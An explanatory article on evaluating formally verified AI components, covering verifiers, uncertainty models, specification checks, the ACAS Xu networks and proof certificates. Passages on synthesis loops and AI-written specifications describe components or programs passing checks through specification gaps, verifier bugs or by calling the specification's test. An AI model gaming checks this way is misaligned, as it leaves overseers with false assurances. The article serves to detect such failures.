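# Evaluating Formally Verified AI Components under Uncertainty

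## What it means for an AI component to be formally verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It belongs to formal methods, a branch of computer science that developed around hardware and software. Chip designers routinely use its tools, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have extended these tools to artificial intelligence, mainly to neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numerical parameters that a computer has tuned on examples.

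A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs that were tried, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. However, the proof is about mathematical objects, namely a formula that represents the network and equations that represent the world around it. Anyone who relies on the proof has to know exactly which formula, equations and set of inputs it covers.

### The general form of a guarantee

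*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. For example, a neural network might steer a warehouse cart along a marked lane. At each time step, the network receives the cart's sideways offset from the centre of the lane, x, and outputs a steering command. The offset is scaled so that the edges of the lane lie at −1 and 1, and the cart has failed if x leaves that range.

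The network is the *component*, the AI part being evaluated. In other cases, the component might be a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) synthesised by a program, or software written by an AI model. The *specification* is a mathematical statement of what the component must do and in which situations. For the cart, it is |x| ≤ 1 at every step, from any starting offset in the lane. The *environment model* describes the component's surroundings. Here it is a function f that gives the next offset from the current offset and the steering command. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute that the component meets the specification under that model. It returns a *verdict* of "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the component breaks the specification. Some verifiers also support a "holds" verdict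 with a proof certificate, which a separate program can check.

Put together, a guarantee has this form:

> Component C meets specification S in every situation that model M allows, provided that assumptions A hold. If the model or the proof relies on data, the guarantee also has a stated confidence.

The assumptions cover whatever the proof takes for granted and the model does not express, such as that the sensor reports the true offset or that nobody has repainted the lane markings. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that people who verify traditional systems often write the environment into the formula to make such assumptions explicit. Seshia and colleagues go further and want designers to look for assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs.

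Choosing how much behaviour the model should allow involves a trade-off. Engineers who verify device drivers or memory protocols usually choose a generous model, one that includes more behaviour than can really occur, because a proof under that model also covers everything that can occur. This works when the boundary between system and environment is clear. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the relevant variables, and they expect a generous model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. A narrower model makes the proof easier, but the guarantee covers less behaviour. The model can also be wrong, and *Sciduction* (2012), an earlier paper on verification and synthesis, warns that verification can miss bugs when the environment model is incorrect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024)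 builds its proposal from the same elements, with a world model in place of M.

Guarantees also differ in how much they cover beyond the network itself. Many cover only the network, such as a guarantee that it gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given photograph. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) calls such properties open-loop. In closed-loop properties, the network's output affects its next input by changing the world. The cart is a closed loop. If π(x) is the network's steering command at offset x, the next offset is g(x) = f(x, π(x)), so the proof has to cover f and π together.

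Some of the benchmarks in that report are similar to the cart. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the distance between the two must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the controlled car's speed. In another, a network steadies a cart on a spring, and all four quantities that describe the cart's motion must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Both requirements are precise and apply only to stated starting ranges and a limited time, so a proof of the first is much weaker than a proof that the cruise control is safe.

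### Three kinds of uncertainty

A model can leave things open in three ways, and they lead to different guarantees.

**Any value in a set may occur.** A bump in the warehouse floor might push the cart sideways by any amount within a range, and the model doesn't specify which amounts are likelier. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The proof must hold for every value, even if the worst one occurs at each step. In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a simple car must reach a target area within ten seconds despite a disturbance in its acceleration anywhere between −0.0001 and 0.0001. A verdict of "holds" covers every disturbance in that range, and the guarantee includes no probability.

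**Values occur with known probabilities.** Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much one measures. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that is pushed twice with the same force but does not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can track. The standard model for this kind of uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of every possible next state. A guarantee over an MDP includes a probability, such as "the cart stays in its lane for an hour with probability at least 0.999".

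**The model itself is not fully known.** Badings and colleagues imagine a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. The car has one true mass, and a better scale would narrow the range. Until then, they argue, nothing justifies assigning probabilities to the values in between. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Nondeterminism is also expressed as a range, but a nondeterministic quantity, such as the push from the floor, can change at every step, while the car's mass is fixed. A proof that lets the mass vary from step to step is still valid, but more pessimistic than necessary.

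The transition probabilities in an MDP are often uncertain because they are estimated from data. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call exact transition probabilities an unrealistic requirement in many real settings. An interval MDP replaces each probability with a range. Suppose an action leads to a good state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to a bad one with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of reaching the good state is 0.6, not 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one and the bad state's can be at most 0.4. A robust guarantee holds even for the worst model the ranges permit.

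Probability and confidence are easy to confuse, but they measure different things, and one guarantee can need both. In the statement about the cart's hour in the lane, 0.999 describes what happens to carts, according to the model. A confidence of 95% describes the statistical procedure that turned data into ranges. If people repeated that procedure many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be true.

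### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most modern network verifiers work by computing bounds. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. It has two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), a common building block that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output subtracts one neuron from the other and adds a half:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The property to prove is that y is positive. It holds because the two terms cancel, so y is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, does not account for this cancellation. It replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time, a procedure called interval bound propagation. Since x lies in [−1, 1], each neuron lies in [0, 1]. The difference of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [−1, 1], and adding 0.5 gives a range of [−0.5, 1.5] for y. The true value of y is always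 within this range, but the range includes negative numbers, so the verdict is "unknown".

The method treats the two neurons as independent, as if one could be 0 while the other is 1. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* and illustrate it with 2x − x. When x lies in [0, 1], the true range of this expression is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2].

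One remedy is branch-and-bound, which splits the input range into pieces and bounds each piece separately. It discards the pieces where the bound proves the property and splits the rest further.

| Range of x | Each neuron | Bounds on y | Is y positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1.5] | unknown |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0.5, 0.5] | holds |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1.5] | unknown |
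| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | unknown |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | unknown |
| each quarter of [0, 1] | a range of width 0.25 | [0.25, 0.75] | holds |

The negative half is verified after one cut. On the positive half, a piece of width w gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w. Splitting that half in two gives a bound of exactly 0, which is not positive, but splitting it into quarters gives 0.25. The negative half and the four quarters together cover every x in [−1, 1], so the property holds everywhere. Splitting tightened the bounds without changing the network.

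Properties that are only just true also take more computation to prove. Proving that y is above 0.49 requires pieces narrower than 0.01, which repeated halving achieves with 128 pieces on the positive half. The number of inputs matters even more. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Cutting every input into four gives 1,024 boxes for a network with five inputs, and a network that takes images has thousands of inputs.

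Better bounds need fewer cuts. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. To bound y from below, take the lower line for the neuron with the plus sign and the upper line for the neuron with the minus sign:

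y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0.5 this gives y ≥ 0, which is much better than −0.5 but still not quite positive. Cutting once, at x = 0, makes ReLU a straight line on each side (0 on the left, x on the right). The lines are then exact, the terms cancel, and the bound is 0.5 with two pieces instead of five.

In practice, a verifier combines several methods. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, it first searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradient towards inputs that might break the property. If it finds none, it computes one round of bounds without splitting, then turns to branch-and-bound. If the time limit runs out before the verifier reaches a result, it returns "unknown".

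### Sound, complete and unknown

Soundness and completeness describe how far one can trust a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it reports every true property as true.

Interval bound propagation is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because its range always contains the true one. Without splitting it is not complete, as the first row of the table shows. Wang and colleagues proved that for any network with finitely many layers, repeated splitting brings the bounds as close to the truth as one likes in finitely many steps. Even so, some true statements remain unproved. The small network always satisfies y ≥ 0.5, but interval arithmetic never proves it, however often the input is split, because every piece with positive x has some width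 w and a lower bound of 0.5 − w. The straight-line bounds prove it after the one cut at zero. Verifiers that split on neurons, treating negative and positive inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, can be complete for ReLU networks because the number of cases is finite, though there may be very many. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case.

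Soundness matters far more than completeness for judging safety. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that looks for counterexamples and returns "holds" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. It is also unsound, because the search can miss counterexamples that exist. SobolBox, a tool of roughly this type, entered the field's annual contest in 2026. It samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs and can return "holds" based on that estimate. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

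*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on that contest and gives a good picture of what verifiers can now do. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The networks have between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

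SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much splitting helps. It searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but it never splits. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but returned "holds" on only 544 tasks, against the winner's 1,982. The winner therefore proved properties on well over a thousand tasks where SuperSimple had no proof. Some of that gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

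An "unknown" result means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its time limit, so it would be wrong to count it as either a pass or a failure of the component. Wang and colleagues' verifier proved a property of an aircraft collision avoidance system within four hours, although an older verifier, Reluplex, had run on it for more than five days without an answer. The right response to "unknown" is to run the verifier longer, try another one or change the network.

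### Synthesis as a loop

A verifier can also help to build the component. The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006. It runs as a loop:

1. A learner proposes a candidate that works on a finite sample of situations.
2. A verifier checks the candidate over every situation that the model allows.
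3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the sample and tries again.

Suppose an early version of the cart's network steers well from every offset in its training sample, but from x = 0.83 the model puts the cart at 1.02, outside the lane. The verifier returns 0.83, the learner adds it to the training sample, and the next candidate must also keep the cart in the lane from there. The loop ends when the verifier proves a candidate correct, when the learner cannot find a candidate that fits the sample, or when time runs out.

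Abate concedes that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but adds that it "surprisingly works" on many problems. This is largely because a poor candidate from the learner only leads to another round, while correctness depends on the verifier alone. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) also makes this last point. But because the loop keeps producing candidates until one passes, it searches for anything the check will accept. The finished component is therefore more likely to pass because of a gap in the specification or a bug in the verifier than one an engineer designed without the check in mind.

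The learner can take many forms. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains two small networks at once for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. One network is the controller, and the other is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that proves the system settles if it falls along every path until the system comes to rest. Training uses counterexamples found by a search, and at the end dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, confirmed that the required conditions hold over the whole region under study. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses a language model as the learner to write regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the model's results, especially when they came in clusters.

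The kind of guarantee also depends on the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) checks a battery controller using sampled behaviour, and the loop stops once the property holds with a desired probability and confidence. That is a legitimate stopping point, but "verified" then means something weaker than it does for a proof over every state, and readers can tell the difference only from the confidence clause of the guarantee.

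### The cart's proof

For the cart, the loop finished and the verifier returned "holds". The proof covers a single step. From any offset x with |x| ≤ 1, the model's next offset g(x) lies between −0.9 and 0.9. In the form that bound-based verifiers use, this is 1 − |g(x)| ≥ 0.1 for every x in [−1, 1].

Proving the bound for one step is enough, because the model's cart ends that step within 0.9 of the centre, which is inside the range the proof started from. The same argument then covers every later step. The specification required the offset to stay within 1, so the proof leaves a *margin* of 0.1 between the proved bound and the required one. The verifier's bounds may be loose, so the true worst offset could well be smaller than 0.9, but 0.1 is the margin to rely on because the proof establishes no more than that.

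The full guarantee is that, under the model f, the network keeps |x| ≤ 1 at every step from every starting offset in the lane. This holds provided that the sensor reports the true offset, the program on the cart computes the same function as the network in the proof, and the cart moves as f predicts. The engineers derived f from the cart's design without using data, so the guarantee has no confidence figure. It covers uncertainty only in the offset, which may take any value from −1 to 1. The floor, the load and the grip of the wheels are fixed in f.

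## Checking that the specification captures what was meant

A verifier only checks a component against its specification, so it can correctly report that the specification holds even when the component does something nobody wanted. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list and writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". Amster, Baker and colleagues point out in *claimcheck* (2026) that a program meets this specification if it always returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

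Four checks catch many errors of this kind. An engineer should check whether any situation satisfies the specification's conditions, whether deliberately broken components fail the specification, how much of the operating range it covers, and whether experts agree that its counterexamples are failures. Most network specifications have the form "if the input satisfies P, then the output satisfies Q", where P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*.

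### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, and its networks are the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. The system advises the drone, called the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified flight hardware has little memory, they then trained networks to imitate the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes.

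*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the verifier of that name, describes the design. The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

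The paper reports verdicts on ten properties:

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, approaching | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all |
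| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 | holds |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |
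| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds |

### Can anything satisfy the precondition?

Property 3 concerns an intruder that flies towards the ownship, so its relative heading must be at least 3.10 radians, close to half a turn. The networks take angles in radians, from −π to π. If an engineer wrote the same bound in degrees, as 177.6, no input would satisfy the precondition, so none could break the property. The property would be *vacuously* true, and the verifier would return "holds" for every network, even one with random weights.

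The usual tools need not flag this mistake. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a specification file in the contest describes a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. If the precondition is empty, no input can fit. An engineer can check for this by keeping the precondition, replacing the postcondition with something impossible, such as 0 > 1, and running the verifier again. A sound verifier can now return "holds" only if the precondition is empty. Otherwise it should produce an input that satisfies the precondition, which the engineer can compare with the intended situation. For the warehouse cart, this check doesn't need a verifier, because x = 0 satisfies |x| ≤ 1.

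Requirements about sequences of events can be vacuous in a less obvious way. "Every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" is true of any system that never gets a request. Under the general definition in *LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware security properties, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to whether the formula holds. The mistake used to be common among chip designers. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

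### Do broken components fail?

In mutation testing, engineers plant faults in a component and run the verifier on each faulty copy, called a mutant. If a harmful mutant passes, the specification is too weak to rule out that fault.

The ACAS Xu properties leave a large gap. Suppose a network ignores its inputs and always gives "strong left" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" 100 and the other three advisories 200. The lowest score determines the advice, so an aircraft that follows this network always turns hard left. Yet the network satisfies properties 1 to 4 everywhere, because the score for "clear of conflict" is below 1,500 and is neither the highest nor the lowest. Properties 5 to 10 concern only five of the 45 networks, so this network could replace any of the other 40 and pass every check in the table. Nobody offered the ten properties as a complete specification, but a reader who sees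 only a list of "holds" verdicts could easily mistake them for one.

The same test is useful for the cart. A network with its steering reversed pushes the cart out of the lane and should get the verdict "violated". The model f contains no bumps or drift, so suppose that an unsteered cart in it keeps its offset. A network that never steers then satisfies the specification |x| ≤ 1. The verifier proved a stronger bound, which excludes this network because a cart that starts at 0.95 must end the step within 0.9, and the unsteered cart stays at 0.95. This is a good reason to report the proved bound along with the specification.

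Software verifiers can run this test on a large scale. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark of real software problems whose solutions come with machine-checked proofs. Its verifiers rejected all but 294 of 25,457 mutants, and all 1,709 program versions from before a bug fix. A person has to check the surviving mutants, because some changes to a program do not affect what it does. The benchmark also uses wrong programs that its makers designed to satisfy the specification. Random changes to a network's weights would probably never produce the hard-left network above.

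A mutation score also needs a baseline. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model wrote a specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter. The verifier accepted the specification, although it required only that a lowercase letter become a capital letter, not necessarily the matching one. Its mutation score was 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact specification. An empty specification, which allows any result, still scored 0.09 because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in one mutant.

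### How much of the operating range is covered?

Each ACAS Xu property applies to a box, meaning a range for each of the five inputs. Comparing the box with the range over which the system should work gives its share of the whole. For property 3:

| Input | Operating range | Range in property 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0.49% |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 | 1.9% |
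| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | −π to π | 3.10 to π | 0.66% |
| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 20% |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 | 20% |

The product of the shares is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 40 million. Five of the ten properties apply to the network for aircraft at the same altitude with no previous turn, and together they cover about 0.07% of its operating range.

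Volume is only a rough guide, because a head-on encounter at close range matters more than its share of the volume suggests. But to calculate it, people have to look at the boundaries, which are sometimes strange. A relative heading of −3.12 radians is as close to head-on as 3.12, yet property 3 excludes it. Property 4 requires a relative heading of exactly 0, so its box has no volume, and it excludes an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a radian.

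Coverage is a bigger problem for properties that engineers state around individual examples. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that such guarantees hold only in small regions around single points. They recommend grouping similar examples with the same label and verifying a region around the centre of each group, which should make the verified regions larger. A monitor can then check during operation whether an input lies in a verified region.

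### Are the counterexamples failures?

Two of the ACAS Xu properties failed, for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers investigated and judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property was too strict. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even though the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because a network disagreed with the table it should imitate. There were already signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The verifier's output was "violated" in both cases, and only people who knew the system could tell whether the property or the network was at fault.

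### Why network properties do not add up to a safe aircraft

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but none of the ten properties mentions one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the networks in closed loop, together with equations for the motion of both aircraft. It counts an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis favours the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The search works backwards from possible collisions, and it usually took less than a minute to find one that the real networks would cause or fail to prevent.

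In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network advises a weak right turn, which brings it back toward that path. About a minute after the start, the aircraft are 254 feet apart, though they would have missed each other without the advice.

None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter, so the collision would still happen even if every network satisfied all ten. Properties 1 to 4, 8 and 10 apply only when the ownship flies at 600 feet per second or more, and properties 5 and 9 apply only when the intruder flies at 400 or less. Property 6 requires almost exactly opposite headings, and property 7 requires a large vertical separation.

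Larger boxes would not be enough either. In another of Bak and Tran's encounters, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, as a sensible property would require, but the ownship is too slow to get clear and the aircraft pass 309 feet apart. Whether an advisory is right depends on how the aircraft responds and on the dozens of advisories that follow, but each of the ten properties describes only a single run of a network. In a third encounter, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, because the angle to the intruder passes −π and the input jumps to π, even though the aircraft have barely moved.

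Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, divide the missing argument into three lemmas:

1. The network has the network property.
2. Any network with that property does its job correctly once it is connected to the code that converts real quantities into its inputs and its outputs back into decisions.
3. Any component that does this job correctly makes the whole system meet its requirement.

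A network verifier proves only the first lemma. Bak and Tran's encounters show that at least one of the other two lemmas is false for the ACAS Xu properties that hold.

Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 unsafe ones per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, so most batches contained none. Bak and Tran also used closed-loop analysis to prove that no collision occurs when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, although the proof is for a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. A closed-loop proof over a narrow range of speeds is better evidence of safety than all ten network properties. The cart's proof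 is also closed-loop.

### Human concepts and input vectors

In ACAS Xu, each input is a physical quantity, so "straight ahead" translates fairly naturally into an angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians. But nobody knows how to write "looks like a 7" as a condition on pixels, so verification researchers usually substitute local robustness. This open-loop property requires the label to stay the same for every image within a small distance ε of a given image, a set called a ball. With ε = 0.03, each pixel's brightness may change by up to 3% of the full scale.

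The ball does not match the concept. If someone shifts a handwritten 7 one pixel to the side, people still read it as a 7, but pixels along its edges change by far more than 3%, so the shifted image lies outside the ball. A ball around an ambiguous digit can also contain images that people would read as different digits.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this second problem produces false alarms. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. In one case, the verifier altered a 0 until the network called it a 6, and the altered image does look like a 6. They inspected the counterexamples for one digit network by hand, and by their counts 79 of 695 (11%) were false alarms of this kind. For one photograph network, the figure was 35 of 615 (6%). They then relaxed the property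 to allow any label that at least three of nine other networks had given the original image. False alarms on the digit network fell to 22 of 682 (3%), and the number of images with a proof of robustness rose from 294 to 307. The study does not cover the opposite error, in which a network keeps answering "0" after the image has turned into a 6 and the verifier reports that the property "holds".

The mismatch is worse for language. The contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe includes networks that classify sentences from 30 numbers. A separate program, the encoder, turns each sentence into these numbers, which form a vector called an embedding. A specification can then cover a box around that vector, but most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues give a simpler example. If "yes" is 0 and "no" is 1, a specification over the range from 0 to 1 also covers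 0.97, which means nothing. They call this mismatch between meaningful values and vectors the embedding gap.

Suppose a chatbot must recognise when a customer wants to know whether it is human. A box around the embedding of "Am I talking to a robot?" might exclude "Is there a real person there?" and include "Am I talking about a robot?" A proof about that box would be correct but would cover the wrong sentences. Evaluators can check for this by collecting paraphrases and near misses that the box's designers have not seen, encoding them, and counting how many paraphrases fall outside the box and how many near misses fall inside.

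### Specifications written by language models

Developers increasingly have a language model translate a requirement from English into a formal language. The result is usually well formed, but it often means something else. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested fairly small models on temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. Without extra help, the best of them wrote well-formed formulas 95.7% of the time, but only 68.5% were equivalent to the expected formula. The paper's tools raised the share of equivalent formulas to 78.6%. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) covers a language for describing whole systems, and every model it tested wrote valid specifications far more often than correct ones. The success rate for the same outputs falls from 18.7% to 1.7% as the definition of "correct" gets stricter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on AI agents,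 cites a benchmark for a planning language on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better on all three tasks, but well-formed output remains poor evidence of correct meaning.

A specification can be wrong because it is too strict. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives an example in which a program must return the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's specification requires every position where the returned string appears to come no later than every position where a longest string appears. In the list "a", "a", the returned string appears at both positions, and the second comes after the first, so no program can satisfy the specification. The specification still compiles, but trying to verify a correct program against it would expose the error.

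Specifications that are too weak are more dangerous because incorrect programs can pass verification against them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications from an English requirement and a C program. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 had bugs. Some of the buggy programs passed verification, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because the model had copied the bug into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. A program can also exploit the specification by calling its test instead of working out the answer, which makes the proof trivial. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), in which one AI agent writes a specification and another writes the program, searches for such programs and removes them from its results.

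A second model can review the translation. Amster and colleagues tested this on 182 small programs that verify even though the requirement or its formal version is defective. They mixed these with correct ones and scored reviewers by averaging the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of defective ones caught. A model that saw the requirement and the specification side by side scored 84% and wrongly rejected a fifth of the correct specifications. Their own method, which scored 93%, uses two models. One describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, so that it cannot read the intended meaning into it, and the other compares that description with the requirement. For example, one function was supposed to remove the first item of a list. The model describing its specification wrote that it removes the last item, and the comparing model caught the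 mistake. Part of the gain came from better instructions, which alone raised the single reviewer's score to 89%. In a variant of the test, the two-model method's advantage over this better-instructed reviewer nearly disappeared with the strongest model.

Ordinary test cases catch many of the same errors. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a specification passes a test if it allows the test's input and guarantees the expected result. For the sorting function, the input 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3. The specification "in increasing order" fails this test because it would also let the function return an empty list. One test is enough to expose this error, the one from the start of this section, but a specification that passes every test may still be wrong for other inputs. Neither method helps if the English requirement is wrong,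 since both take it as correct.

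## Rechecking a verdict with an independent certificate

When the synthesis loop ends with "holds", the verdict applies to the network that the verifier examined, which may not be the one that goes into the cart. Engineers often fine-tune a network afterwards, or export it to a file format that keeps fewer digits of each weight, and even a small change can break the property. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 from the first section always satisfies y ≥ 0.5, but if the export changes the weight inside the second neuron from 1 to 1.001, y is 0.499 at x = 1. The final check should therefore start from the exported file.

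The verifier inside the loop may also be approximate. A quick search that misses some counterexamples can guide a learner, as it did for the Lorenz controller mentioned earlier, but it can't support a final verdict. Running a second verifier helps, though it may share a bug with the first. Evidence that other people can check without trusting either verifier is better.

A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can run the counterexample through the network and see whether the property fails. For the early version of the cart's network, this means computing the steering command at x = 0.83 and putting it into f, which gives 1.02. The replay should use the final network and the original specification, because some verifiers work on a simplified network and can return an input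 that violates the property only there. If the replay shows no violation, the verdict becomes "unknown", not "holds".

A "holds" verdict has no single input to replay, so it needs a proof certificate.

### Farkas certificates for networks

To prove a property, a verifier can write the network, the input range and the negation of the property as constraints, and show that no numbers satisfy all of them. If the constraints are linear, there is always a simple proof: multiply each constraint by a nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction.

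The constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 contradict each other. The second is the same as −x ≤ −2, and multiplying both by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The multipliers, here 1 and 1, form a *Farkas certificate*. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives three tests for a checker to run. No multiplier may be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The variables must cancel. The number left on the right must be below zero. A checker can run these tests in exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot affect the result, even if the verifier used rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers.

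The multipliers are not always 1. In a small example network from Isac and colleagues, the output is y = a + 2b, where a and b are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, and the property is that y stays above −1. A counterexample would have to satisfy −a ≤ 0, −b ≤ 0 and y ≤ −1. With multipliers 1, 2 and 1, these inequalities add up to y − a − 2b ≤ −1. Since y = a + 2b, the left side is 0, and the result is again 0 ≤ −1.

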